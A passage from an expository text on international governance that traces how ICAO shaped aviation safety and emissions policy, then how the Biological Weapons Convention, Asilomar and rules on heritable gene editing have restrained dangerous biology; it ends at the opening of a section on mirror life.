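In the preamble, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1953), the governments hoped that civil aviation would "create and preserve friendship" between peoples, but feared that its abuse could threaten everyone's security. They wanted it to develop in a safe and orderly way, with equal opportunity for all countries.

Under Article 1, every state has complete sovereignty over the airspace above its territory, so an airline needs a country's permission to run a scheduled service there. The conference could not agree on how to divide the routes, and governments have mostly negotiated them in pairs ever since. In their chapter on ICAO in Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), David Heffernan and Rachel Schwartz suggest that the result is too protectionist.

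Article 44 lists nine aims for ICAO, including promoting safety, giving every member a fair chance to run international airlines, and meeting people's need for safe and economical air transport. Four are about helping aviation grow or develop, and none gives ICAO the job of deciding how much flying the world should have. Article 55 preserves a trace of the rejected ownership scheme by letting ICAO's governing Council study international ownership of airlines on the main routes.

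### From a proposal to a rule

A new safety standard often starts with an accident. ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists investigators' recommendations among the sources of new work. ICAO's Air Navigation Commission, a group of technical experts nominated by governments, gives the problem to a panel of specialists from governments and industry. The panel drafts a standard, and the Commission sends it to all members and to industry for comment, then revises it before the Council votes. ICAO says this usually takes about two years from proposal to adoption. ICAO now maintains more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices in 19 annexes to the convention.

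The ICAO Council adopts a standard by a two-thirds vote. That has meant 27 votes since June 2026, when governments enlarged the Council from 36 states to 40, according to CAPA's *ICAO Council to expand from 36 to 40 member states* (2026). ICAO's member countries then have about three months to object, and the standard takes effect unless a majority of them, at least 97, object. Countries that don't respond are therefore counted as consenting, whereas the nuclear review conferences need consensus.

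Governments accept this partly because they can opt out. Under Article 38, a state that cannot or will not follow a standard notifies ICAO of the difference, and ICAO tells the other member states. But other countries have to recognise a pilot's licence or an aircraft's safety certificate only if it meets ICAO's minimum standards. If it falls short, the pilot or aircraft needs special permission to fly abroad.

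ICAO's age limit for pilots on international airline flights with two or more pilots is 65. In 2023, when Congress considered raising the US limit to 67, opponents pointed out that the older pilots would still be unable to fly most international routes. Congress kept the limit at 65. The United States could have told ICAO that its rule differed from the international standard, but it could not have made other countries admit the pilots.

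### Why accident investigators do not assign blame

The country where an accident happens has to investigate it. Under Annex 13, which the Council first adopted in 1951, the countries that designed, built, registered and operated the aircraft can all send representatives. The annex says the investigation's sole purpose is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. A mechanic who expects to go to prison for a mistake has a strong reason to hide it. Courts can still punish people, but they are supposed to do so in separate proceedings.

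On 1 July 2002 a Russian airliner and a cargo aircraft were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried a device that detects nearby aircraft and tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. The cargo crew's device told them to descend, and they did. The Russian crew's device told them to climb, but a Swiss air traffic controller had just told them to descend. They obeyed the controller, and the collision killed all 71 people on the two aircraft.

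German investigators of the 2002 Überlingen mid-air collision found that international rules did not make it clear enough whether pilots should follow the air traffic controller or the onboard collision-avoidance system when their instructions conflicted. ICAO changed its procedures in 2003 so that pilots must follow the system. A Swiss court separately convicted four employees of the air traffic control company in 2007.

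This lesson could have come sooner. Two Japanese airliners had nearly collided in January 2001 after one crew followed a controller instead of the device. Japanese investigators asked ICAO for a clearer rule, but did not publish their report until July 2002. Delay is still a problem. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines, has complained that late investigations hold back safety improvements, according to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*.

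### Audits, ratings and bans

ICAO audits governments, not airlines. Since 1999 it has checked whether each government has the laws, staff and procedures to supervise aviation in its own country, and it publishes the results. In recent years governments worldwide have had, on average, roughly 70 per cent of what the auditors look for. Accident investigation is usually one of the weakest areas. A country with a poor score may still have a good airline, because the score measures only the government's offices and procedures.

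If auditors find something dangerous, ICAO can publish a warning, but it cannot ground airlines. In 2015 it warned that Thailand was not examining its airlines properly before licensing them. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating. Thailand then reformed its regulator and examined its airlines again. ICAO withdrew the warning in 2017, but the United States did not restore the higher rating until 2025.

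The American ratings date from 1992, two years after a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel near New York and crashed, killing 73 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, puts a country in Category 1 if its government meets ICAO standards and in Category 2 if it does not. Heffernan and Schwartz report that after the FAA moved Mexico to Category 2 in May 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones or let American partners sell tickets on their aircraft under the partners' own flight numbers. The FAA gave Mexico technical help and restored its Category 1 rating in September 2023.

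The European Union bans individual airlines, and sometimes all the airlines of a country. It adopted a common list in 2006, two years after an Egyptian charter aircraft crashed into the Red Sea and killed 148 people, most of them French. Switzerland had banned the airline in 2002 over safety failings, but French holidaymakers had no easy way to find out. In June 2025 the list had 169 airlines, 142 of them because their governments did not supervise them well enough.

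These restrictions resemble the Montreal Protocol's limits on trade with non-members, since a government that ignores the rules loses business. But they give most of the power to countries with large markets, and they penalise well-run airlines along with badly run ones in the same country.

They also work less well against a large country that is willing to be isolated. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, sanctions required foreign leasing companies to take back aircraft they had rented to Russian airlines. Russia re-registered hundreds of these aircraft, although the Chicago Convention allows an aircraft only one valid registration. ICAO issued a warning, the EU banned the airlines concerned, and China reportedly refused to admit the re-registered aircraft. But Russian airlines kept flying them within Russia, where ICAO could not stop them.

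### How safe has flying become?

In *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (2024), Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated passengers' risk of dying on commercial flights worldwide.

| Years | Risk of death per flight |
|---|---|
| **1968–77** | 1 in 350,000 |
| **1978–87** | 1 in 750,000 |
| **1988–97** | 1 in 1.3 million |
| **1998–2007** | 1 in 2.7 million |
| **2008–17** | 1 in 7.9 million |
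| **2018–22** | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk fell by a factor of about 39 over half a century, while passenger numbers grew enormously. Airlines carried nearly 5 billion passengers in 2025, according to an ICAO statement reproduced in *ICAO Analysis Reveals Major Priorities for Air Transport Safety* (Masson, 2026).

ICAO's latest figures show fewer accidents but more deaths. Uniting Aviation's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge* reports 2.2 accidents per million departures in 2025, down from 2.6 in 2024, and four fatal accidents, down from ten. But deaths rose from 296 to 387. The Flight Safety Foundation attributes 260 of the 2025 deaths to the crash of an Air India Boeing 787 at Ahmedabad in June 2025.

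A single year's results are weak evidence of a trend. If the true average were seven fatal accidents a year, chance would typically move the count by about √7, or 2.6, in either direction. Ten accidents in one year and four in the next would not be unusual even if nothing had changed. The totals also depend on what one counts. IATA (2026) reports a lower accident rate for 2025 (1.32 per million flights) but eight fatal accidents.

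### Who deserves the credit?

Aviacionaldia quotes Toshiyuki Onuma, the president of ICAO's Council, as saying that the 2025 results reflected "ICAO's leadership over decades" of work with states and industry. He is not a neutral judge of ICAO's role, and the history of some of the most important safety devices suggests that others usually led.

Pilots used to fly working aircraft into hillsides in poor visibility fairly often. Around 1970 the engineer Don Bateman and his colleagues developed an alarm that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. The United States required airlines to fit it in the mid-1970s, and an ICAO standard followed some years later. The collision-avoidance device that both aircraft carried at Überlingen has a similar history. The US Congress made it compulsory after a collision over Cerritos, California, in 1986, and American airliners had it by the end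 of 1993. In 1996, two airliners without it collided near Delhi, killing 349 people. ICAO did not require it worldwide until 2003. ICAO spread the requirement to countries that might not have adopted it alone, but it would have saved more lives by acting sooner.

Much of the improvement also came from better aircraft. Jet engines fail far less often than the piston engines they replaced, and an airline in a poor country that buys a new Airbus gets most of the engineering that an airline in France does. Insurers and leasing companies, which can lose more than a hundred million dollars on one aircraft, press airlines to be careful. IATA requires its member airlines to pass its own safety audit.

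But engineering cannot be the whole explanation, because the risk still varies enormously between countries that fly similar aircraft. Barnett and Reig Torra sorted countries into three groups by safety record and found that passengers in the worst group were about 36 times as likely to die as those in the best. Old aircraft, mountains and poor airports explain some of that gap, but training and supervision probably explain a good deal of it. ICAO's standards apply equally to all three groups, so a standard evidently does little for passengers until a competent national regulator puts it into practice.

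Nobody has a good estimate of how safe flying would be without ICAO. The United States would probably have imposed its own rules on airlines that wanted to fly there. Julia Morse, in another chapter of the Microsoft collection, links ICAO's success directly to support from powerful countries such as the United States. But pilots crossing a dozen countries would still have needed common signals, charts and procedures, and it is hard to see how they could have had them without something like ICAO.

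### The Boeing 737 MAX

A manufacturer's home country approves its new aircraft. Other countries mostly accept that approval, or check only selected parts of the design, since it would be wasteful for 193 governments to each test everything. This arrangement relies heavily on the home country's regulator.

To compete with a new Airbus, Boeing gave its 737 larger engines and mounted them further forward. This changed how the aircraft handled in some steep manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that it was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing also wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to switch to the new one without simulator training, and it left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees, and some of its own specialists did not know that Boeing had made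 MCAS much more powerful during development.

In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the plane crashed, killing 189 people. The FAA told pilots what to do if the nose kept dropping, and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The agency estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed for the same reason, killing 157 people.

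China grounded the 737 MAX the next day, and the EU did so on 12 March. The FAA said that evening that it saw no basis for a grounding, then ordered one on 13 March. ICAO had no power to make the decision for any state. Heffernan and Schwartz cite the case as an example of how grounding an unsafe aircraft falls to individual states.

The market pressure that disciplined Mexico and Thailand did not work on the United States, because no country could realistically shut out American airlines and aircraft over poor supervision. ICAO's auditors had given the American system high marks. Other governments eventually used their sovereignty over airspace to overrule the FAA, but they had trusted it for five months after the first crash.

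Foreign regulators have trusted the FAA's certification less since the 737 MAX crashes. European regulators did their own tests before they let the plane fly again in January 2021, two months after the FAA had. Chinese airlines resumed flights with it only in 2023. In December 2020 the US Congress tightened the FAA's control over the company employees who do checks on its behalf. Extra foreign tests take time and money, but they can catch a design mistake that would otherwise reach every country that buys the plane.

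### Emissions and offsets

Aviation produces about 2.5 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave ICAO the task of dealing with those from international flights. In 2012 the EU, impatient with ICAO, began to charge airlines, including foreign ones, for emissions on flights to and from Europe. China, India, Russia and the United States objected, and the EU confined the charge to flights within Europe. In 2016 ICAO's members agreed on a weaker scheme, the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA).

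Under CORSIA, airlines pay only for emissions above a baseline, which is now 85 per cent of the 2019 level. They do so by buying credits, each of which is supposed to represent a tonne of carbon dioxide that somebody else has avoided or removed. Suppose the routes it covers produced 100 million tonnes in 2019 and produce 102 million this year. The excess over the baseline is

102 − 85 = 17 million tonnes,

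which is one sixth of this year's total. Each airline therefore buys credits for one sixth of its own emissions. If a credit costs $20, the airline pays about $3.33 for each tonne it emits, and a passenger responsible for half a tonne on a long flight adds about $1.67 to the airline's costs. Such a small amount is unlikely to change how many people fly or which aircraft airlines buy.

The credits may also represent smaller emissions savings than stated, since researchers have repeatedly found that the savings from offset projects are exaggerated. Participation is voluntary until 2027, and Heffernan and Schwartz report that China and Russia declined to join early because they thought the targets unfair to developing countries. The scheme's defenders can reply that no other industry has a worldwide arrangement of this kind, and that airlines now have to measure and report their emissions. These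 are useful steps, but they give airlines little reason to emit less.

### Military aircraft and flight MH17

The Chicago Convention covers only civil aircraft, although the governments that agreed it in 1944 had just seen bombers destroy cities. Article 3 exempts aircraft in military, customs and police service, requiring only that states give "due regard" to the safety of civil flights. Civil and military aircraft still share airspace. In January 2025 an American army helicopter that was not broadcasting its position collided with an airliner near Washington, killing 67 people.

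In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing all 269 people on board. ICAO's members responded by adding Article 3 bis to the convention. The article, which took effect in 1998, forbids states from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. On 17 July 2014 a Russian-made missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing 298 people. Russian-backed separatists were fighting the Ukrainian army there. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men in their absence and sentenced them to life in prison.

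The Netherlands and Australia brought a case against Russia to ICAO's Council that same year. In May 2025 the Council voted that their claims were, in ICAO's words, "well founded in fact and in law". It had never decided the substance of a dispute between members. The Council issued its formal decision on 30 June and told Russia to negotiate with both countries over reparations.

Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice in September 2025. Under Article 86 of the convention, an appeal suspends a Council ruling against a state, even one over the shooting down of an airliner, whereas a ruling that an airline is breaking the rules normally stays in force during an appeal.

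Russia mainly argues that the convention does not apply to armed conflict, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Files ICJ Appeal Over MH17 Plane Crash Ruling* (2025). It relies on Article 89, which preserves the freedom of action of states affected by war. This defence is awkward because Russia denied in 2014 that it was fighting in Ukraine, although the article also covers neutral countries. Pezzano's *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention* (2026) considers whether a state that started a war may rely on the article at all. If the court accepts Russia's argument, the ban on shooting at airliners will be weakest during armed conflict, when they most need protection.

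Russia also complains that Council members are government representatives, not independent judges. Its foreign ministry accuses them of bias and of ignoring evidence against Ukraine, according to TASS's *ICAO chooses to simply rubber-stamp MH17 crash investigation*. The first complaint is fair, since the Council is a political body and some of its members had openly taken sides. But the European Court of Human Rights, whose judges are independent, also found Russia responsible in July 2025.

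By 2021, the International Court of Justice had heard appeals from the ICAO Council on only two occasions, in 1972 and 2020, both about whether the Council could hear a case (*Appeal Relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council*, 2021). The court now also has an appeal from Iran (ICJ, 2025). Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom had taken Iran to the Council after Iranian forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020, killing 176 people.

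Russia filed its detailed arguments in June 2026 and has paid the MH17 families nothing. So far it has mostly lost standing. It lost its seat on the Council in 2022 and failed to regain it in 2025. Ryan's *Russia ICAO Rejoin Bid Blocked* reports that it got 87 of the 93 votes it needed, which is still a lot for a country that the Council had found responsible for destroying an airliner only months before. In November 2026 Russia did not run for any of the four new seats, which Ukraine's foreign minister claimed as a success in UNN's *Russia did not even dare to run for the ICAO Council*.

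### Who sets aviation's course?

Noise is probably the best example of ICAO changing what the industry builds. It adopted noise limits in 1971, and in 1990 its members agreed to phase out the loudest jets by 2002. Airlines replaced or modified them, and people who live near airports benefited. Even here, ICAO followed the United States, which had set its own limits in 1969. ICAO's carbon dioxide standard for new aircraft, adopted in 2017, has been less demanding. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, calculated that the average airliner delivered in 2019 already met the limits due in 2028.

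Governments can stop aviation. On 11 September 2001 American controllers cleared about 4,500 aircraft from the country's skies within hours, and in 2020 pandemic travel restrictions helped to cut the world's passenger numbers by about 60 per cent. But each government acted under its own authority, and governments have seldom acted together to decide how much people fly, on what fuel or between which places. Airlines, a few manufacturers and the governments of the largest markets have mostly decided these things, and ICAO has made the resulting air travel much safer than it would otherwise have been.

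This has served passengers very well, but most people do not fly. Stefan Gössling and Andreas Humpe estimated in 2020 that only about 11 per cent of the world's population flew in 2018, and that 1 per cent of the population accounted for about half of the emissions from commercial passenger flights.

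## What has held back dangerous biology?

A treaty bans biological weapons, while national rules and agreements among scientists cover risky civilian research. This is nearly the reverse of aviation, where the Chicago Convention regulates civil aircraft and mostly excludes military ones. The biological weapons treaty is legally binding but has no inspectors. The scientists' agreements had no legal force at first, but at least one of them worked better than the treaty.

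### A ban on purposes

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. Under the treaty text published by the U.S. Department of State, its members promise never to make, store or acquire microbes or toxins of kinds and in amounts that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". They also may not have equipment for using them as weapons.

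Under the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, whether it is legal to grow an organism depends on the purpose. A company may grow anthrax bacteria to make a vaccine, and an army may keep some to test its protective equipment, but growing the same bacteria to fill bombs is illegal. This rule covers organisms nobody had thought of in 1972, including those genetic engineers might make. But an inspector who found anthrax would have to work out what it was for. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report had proposed to avoid this problem with nuclear energy by making any uranium mine outside an international authority's control a violation, whatever its purpose.

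*Biological Weapons Convention*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), lists 189 members of the treaty. They promise not to help anyone else acquire biological weapons, and to share equipment and knowledge for peaceful uses (access to vaccines and genetic resources is a separate dispute). A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council.

Early British proposals had provided for outside checks, but in 1971 the Soviet Union would agree to a treaty only if it left them out. Britain and the United States accepted this partly because they thought they were giving up little. Britain had ended its biological weapons programme in the 1950s, and President Nixon had renounced biological warfare in November 1969. Both countries also had nuclear weapons, and germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the side that uses them. When the General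 Assembly approved the text by 110 votes to 0, France abstained, partly because it thought the controls inadequate.

Checks would also have been harder to carry out than nuclear safeguards. Inspectors can keep accounts of plutonium because it is scarce and does not reproduce. But a gram of bacteria that doubled every hour would, with unlimited food, grow to about a tonne in 20 hours. An inspector would therefore learn almost nothing from a missing gram, and a government could destroy its whole stock before a visit and grow it again afterwards.

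### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union greatly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, although it was one of the three governments responsible for the treaty's official records.

Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that also made vaccines and medicines. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas found that many Soviet officials believed the United States had never really stopped its own weapons work, and that this belief helped drive the Soviet programme. American intelligence may have strengthened the belief by feeding the Soviets false information about American weapons work. In the earlier race example, a state that expects its rival to build does better to build as well.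 The deception made the Soviets more likely to expect this of the United States, and there were no inspectors to correct them.

At its peak the programme employed between 25,000 and 32,000 people in 20 to 30 laboratories and institutes, plus about 10,000 in Defence Ministry laboratories, according to FAS. Other estimates differ, but by all of them it was the largest biological weapons programme in the world.

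In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The government blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory, but they could not prove it, and the Soviet Union could have vetoed any complaint to the Security Council. In 1992, 13 years later, President Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible. A team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson then visited the city and found that nearly all the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on a single day.

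Western governments learned the programme's true size from defectors. The first, who left in October 1989, was the director of one of Biopreparat's four main research institutes, according to slides from the University of Maryland (2013). The second, Ken Alibek, had been Biopreparat's deputy director and defected in 1992. That year Russia agreed to let British and American experts visit suspected sites, but the visits stopped within a few years. Outsiders have never seen inside three of the military laboratories, and Leitenberg and Zilinskas think parts of the programme may survive.

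Without inspectors, false accusations are also hard to refute. From 1949 until the late 1980s, Soviet officials accused the United States of using biological weapons, most famously in the Korean War, and all of these charges were fabrications, according to testimony in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). In 2022 Russia asked the Security Council to investigate laboratories in Ukraine that had received American money. Only China voted with Russia, and the United States, Britain and France voted against. An inspectorate that other countries trusted could have settled the matter much more convincingly than a vote.

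### The inspection plan of 2001

In September 1994 the treaty's members set up a group to draft a legally binding supplement. Dando and Whitby (2025), two of the campaigners involved, recount the history of this process. By spring 2001 the group's chairman had a draft of about 200 pages. Under this draft, states would declare the laboratories and factories most relevant to the treaty. A new organisation would visit a random selection of them and could investigate a suspected violation if a member asked.

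The United States rejected the draft that July. Its delegate said the inspections would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American companies and of the country's defences against biological attack. American officials also feared for their export controls, which some developing countries wanted to abolish as part of the deal. Wasil and colleagues cite the case as an example of how the openness required for verification can conflict with protecting company secrets.

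An invented example shows why the Americans doubted the inspections. Suppose that 2 of 1,000 declared factories make weapons, and that a visit correctly raises the alarm at 80 per cent of guilty factories but also at 5 per cent of innocent ones. Visits to all of them would produce on average

2 × 0.8 = 1.6 correct alarms and 998 × 0.05 = 49.9 false ones,

so an accused factory would be guilty only about 3 per cent of the time. A second, independent check on those that failed the first would raise the figure to about 34 per cent. This is far too low for a conviction but a good reason to look more closely.

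In the 1990s, UN inspectors in Iraq showed that such clues can together point to a weapons program. Before they found any weapons, they noticed that Iraq had imported far more of the nutrients used to grow bacteria than its hospitals could have needed. Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had produced biological agents. But those inspectors had much greater powers than the draft would have given inspectors, because Iraq had just lost a war.

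The American government was probably right that the plan would have missed a careful cheat. But the plan would still have raised the risk of being caught, and deterrence does not require certain detection. The United States also had no comparable plan of its own. That December, on the last day of a conference of all the members, it proposed ending the drafting group's mandate. This angered the members so much that they suspended the conference for a year.

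Inspectors would have been little use against the anthrax letters sent to American journalists and senators that autumn, which killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who killed himself before he could be tried. A scientific review later found that the laboratory evidence against him was not conclusive. If the FBI was right, the anthrax came from a defensive programme, which the treaty allows.

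### The talks in 2026

In 2022 the members set up a new Working Group to strengthen the treaty. Its draft report would create one body to follow developments in science and another to arrange help for poorer members. On verification, it would only start another round of discussions, so there would still be no inspectors even if every government accepted the report.

Governments had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the text by the end of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) working group's August 2026 session, according to *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) by Richard Guthrie, who reports from the meetings. That figure is a poor guide to how close they are to a deal, because each agreed passage lapses if they cannot accept the whole text, and the remaining paragraphs are the ones they have disagreed on for decades.

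The hardest dispute concerns trade. Importing countries want to challenge refusals to sell them equipment or organisms, while exporting countries insist on deciding for themselves whether a sale might help someone make a weapon. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists this dispute as unresolved. Verification is another difficulty. President Trump told the UN in September 2025 that his government would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with the help of AI, but the American delegation in Geneva later raised questions about the words "legally-binding".

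The group works by consensus, like the nuclear review conferences, whereas ICAO would have put most of the disputed questions to a vote. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and in August the United States stood alone on several points. The Iranian and American delegations also both asked for more time to study a paragraph.

The last session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026, before a conference of all the members in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement the whole process could implode. Some delegates are already wondering whether a different forum would work better. Guthrie suggests the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons and contains no promise of technical help that members could dispute.

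### Why have so few states wanted these weapons?

CBW Events gives the convention a large part of the credit for keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread. But the Soviet government wanted the weapons, signed the treaty and built them anyway, which is strong evidence against giving the convention most of the credit. South Africa was also a member when it ran a smaller programme in the 1980s. Britain and the United States ended their programmes before the treaty existed.

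Lack of demand is a major reason states have held back. A disease that takes days to work and may spread to a state's allies is a worse deterrent than a missile. Technical difficulty matters more for small groups. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts to use anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s killed no one, and it then turned to the nerve gas sarin. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that much of the necessary skill is practical knowledge that research teams build up over years and cannot easily pass on in writing.

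The treaty probably still helps to restrain governments. None now says openly that it has biological weapons or wants them, so any programme has to be secret, which makes it harder to recruit scientists, train troops and threaten anyone. But if new methods made the weapons more precise and easier to produce, restraint would have to depend on the treaty far more than it ever has.

### The biologists who stopped their own experiments

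In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters. Other biologists asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people, and Berg put the experiment off.

Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer found a fairly simple way to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. Many laboratories could soon make such combinations, called recombinant DNA. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and on experiments that would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The group could not enforce this, but as far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

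In February 1975 about 150 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume research on recombinant DNA. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment.

| Estimated risk | What the organisers meant by it | Precautions |
|---|---|---|
| **Minimal** | Scientists can judge the hazard and expect very little | Ordinary good laboratory practice |
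| **Low** | A new organism that probably spreads and causes disease no more than its parent | Protective clothing and equipment that limits airborne droplets |
| **Moderate** | A real chance of making something that causes disease or upsets nature | Restricted rooms at lower air pressure, and weakened bacteria |
| **High** | Severe danger to workers or the public | Sealed laboratories with airlocks, and weakened bacteria |

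The weakened bacteria mattered because they did not depend on staff being careful. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama bred a strain of *E. coli* that needed nutrients it could not find outside a laboratory, so it would die if it escaped. The meeting also kept a few experiments off limits, such as those with DNA from highly dangerous germs.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the country's biology research, turned this scheme into guidelines in June 1976. A scientist who broke them could lose public funding. The guidelines did not bind private companies, although most said they would follow them.

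The rules then loosened as evidence came in. At the NIH, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. Hardly any mice became infected, although tiny doses of the virus itself infected them easily. From 1979 the NIH relaxed the guidelines in several steps, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary precautions. In 1982 American regulators approved insulin made by engineered bacteria.

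James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, signed the 1974 letter but later decided that the fuss had been a mistake. The experiments did turn out to be safe, but the biologists could not have known that in 1974, and the pause delayed their work by less than a year. Their precautions were also easy to remove once they knew more, which fits Collingridge's advice to keep mistakes correctable.

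This is the clearest case in biology of a rule restraining research, because the experiments were easy and the scientists badly wanted to do them. But conditions favoured compliance, since few laboratories were involved, most depended on public grants, and everyone expected the pause to be short. Biologists might have been less cooperative if they had had to give up their work permanently.

### What Asilomar left out

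The organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. They treated recombinant DNA mainly as a problem of laboratory safety, which biologists could claim to understand best. Senator Edward Kennedy complained soon afterwards that scientists alone had decided to impose the moratorium and then to lift it. The historian Susan Wright and the legal scholar Sheila Jasanoff have since developed this criticism. Once the question was how to do the experiments safely, it was hard for anyone to ask who would own the results, or whether some experiments should happen at all.

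Berg replied that the participants had only three and a half days, and that a wider agenda would have prevented agreement. He had a point, since diplomats have now spent several years on a much broader agenda for the biological weapons treaty. The questions about human genes were also remote in 1975, when nobody could edit a human embryo.

The Asilomar meeting left out weapons, although Soviet biologists attended and their government was then setting up Biopreparat, partly to apply the new genetics to weapons. Discussing weapons at the meeting is unlikely to have stopped that program. But the resulting guidelines dealt with accidents and offered no protection against a government or a person who intended harm.

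The public did get a say in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where in 1976 the city council halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and asked a panel of residents to study them. The panel included a nurse, a businessman and an engineer but no molecular biologist. After months of hearings, the city let the work go ahead under the federal guidelines with extra conditions. This suggests that Asilomar's organisers had less reason to fear outsiders than some of them thought.

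### Children with edited genes

The question that Asilomar postponed became practical after 2012, when researchers turned a bacterial defence system called CRISPR into a cheap tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. If a doctor edits a patient's blood cells, the patient's children don't inherit the change, but heritable genome editing alters an embryo, egg or sperm, and the resulting child can pass the change on to later generations.

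In December 2015 scientists from many countries met in Washington at a summit organised by the American, British and Chinese scientific academies. In their closing statement, the organisers supported laboratory research but called it "irresponsible" to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until there was good evidence that doing so was safe and effective, and broad agreement in society that the proposed use was appropriate. They did not say how anyone would measure such agreement, and they avoided the word "moratorium".

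He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, went ahead anyway. He recruited couples in which the man had HIV, and used CRISPR on their embryos to disable CCR5, a gene that most strains of the virus need to enter cells. Twin girls were born in 2018. He revealed their birth that November, just before a second summit, in Hong Kong, and seems to have expected praise. A third child was born in 2019.

He Jiankui's experiment gave the children little in return for the risk. Doctors could already keep a father's HIV from reaching a child by washing his sperm. The edits did not match the natural mutation that protects some people, and at least one twin appeared to have a mixture of edited and unedited cells. A Chinese court found that He and two colleagues had forged ethics documents, and sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. Several American scientists had known of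 his plans, and some had tried to talk him out of them, but none had reported him publicly.

China has since made it a crime to implant an edited human embryo. Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed the policies of 106 countries in 2020 and found that 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with possible exceptions. No country explicitly allowed it. In 2019 the biologist Denis Rebrikov said that he wanted to edit embryos too, and Russia's health ministry called his idea premature. He is not known to have implanted any.

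Scientists have disagreed about how firmly to restrict heritable gene editing. In 2019 Eric Lander, Emmanuelle Charpentier and 16 others proposed a moratorium of perhaps five years. Each country could then decide for itself after a public debate. Opponents feared that a ban would be hard to lift, and preferred to set the safety standards that a first trial would have to meet. A third summit in 2023 concluded only that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time". In May 2025 three international bodies representing gene-therapy scientists and companies went further and called for a ten-year moratorium.

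Several companies have nevertheless started work. In November 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that a San Francisco company called Preventive had raised $30 million, with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase among its backers. Preventive said that it would not attempt a pregnancy until research had shown the method was safe. It could not lawfully begin a trial in the United States, because since the end of 2015 Congress has barred the drug regulator from considering applications. But a company can look for a country with looser rules, and the *Journal* reported that Preventive had considered the United Arab Emirates.

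So far, lack of demand has probably restrained heritable editing more than rules have. If both parents carry one copy of a gene for a recessive disease such as cystic fibrosis, each embryo has a one in four chance of inheriting the disease. Doctors can test the embryos and implant a healthy one. With four embryos, the chance that all are affected is

(1/4)⁴ = 1/256,

or about 0.4 per cent. Only a few couples, such as two people who both have the disease, can expect every embryo to be affected and would need editing to have a healthy child of their own.

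Editing human embryos is also still unreliable. In 2020 Dieter Egli's group at Columbia University tried to correct a gene for blindness in human embryos and found that in many of them, cells lost much or all of the chromosome carrying the gene. The rules failed to stop He Jiankui, but they may well have stopped Rebrikov, and they keep companies cautious. They will matter much more if editing becomes safe and someone offers parents taller or cleverer children. That is a long way off because thousands of genetic differences influence such traits, but demand could be much greater than for editing to prevent disease.

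### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. Living things build proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and DNA from right-handed sugars. Chemists can make the opposite versions, which interest drug companies because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of these reversed molecules.

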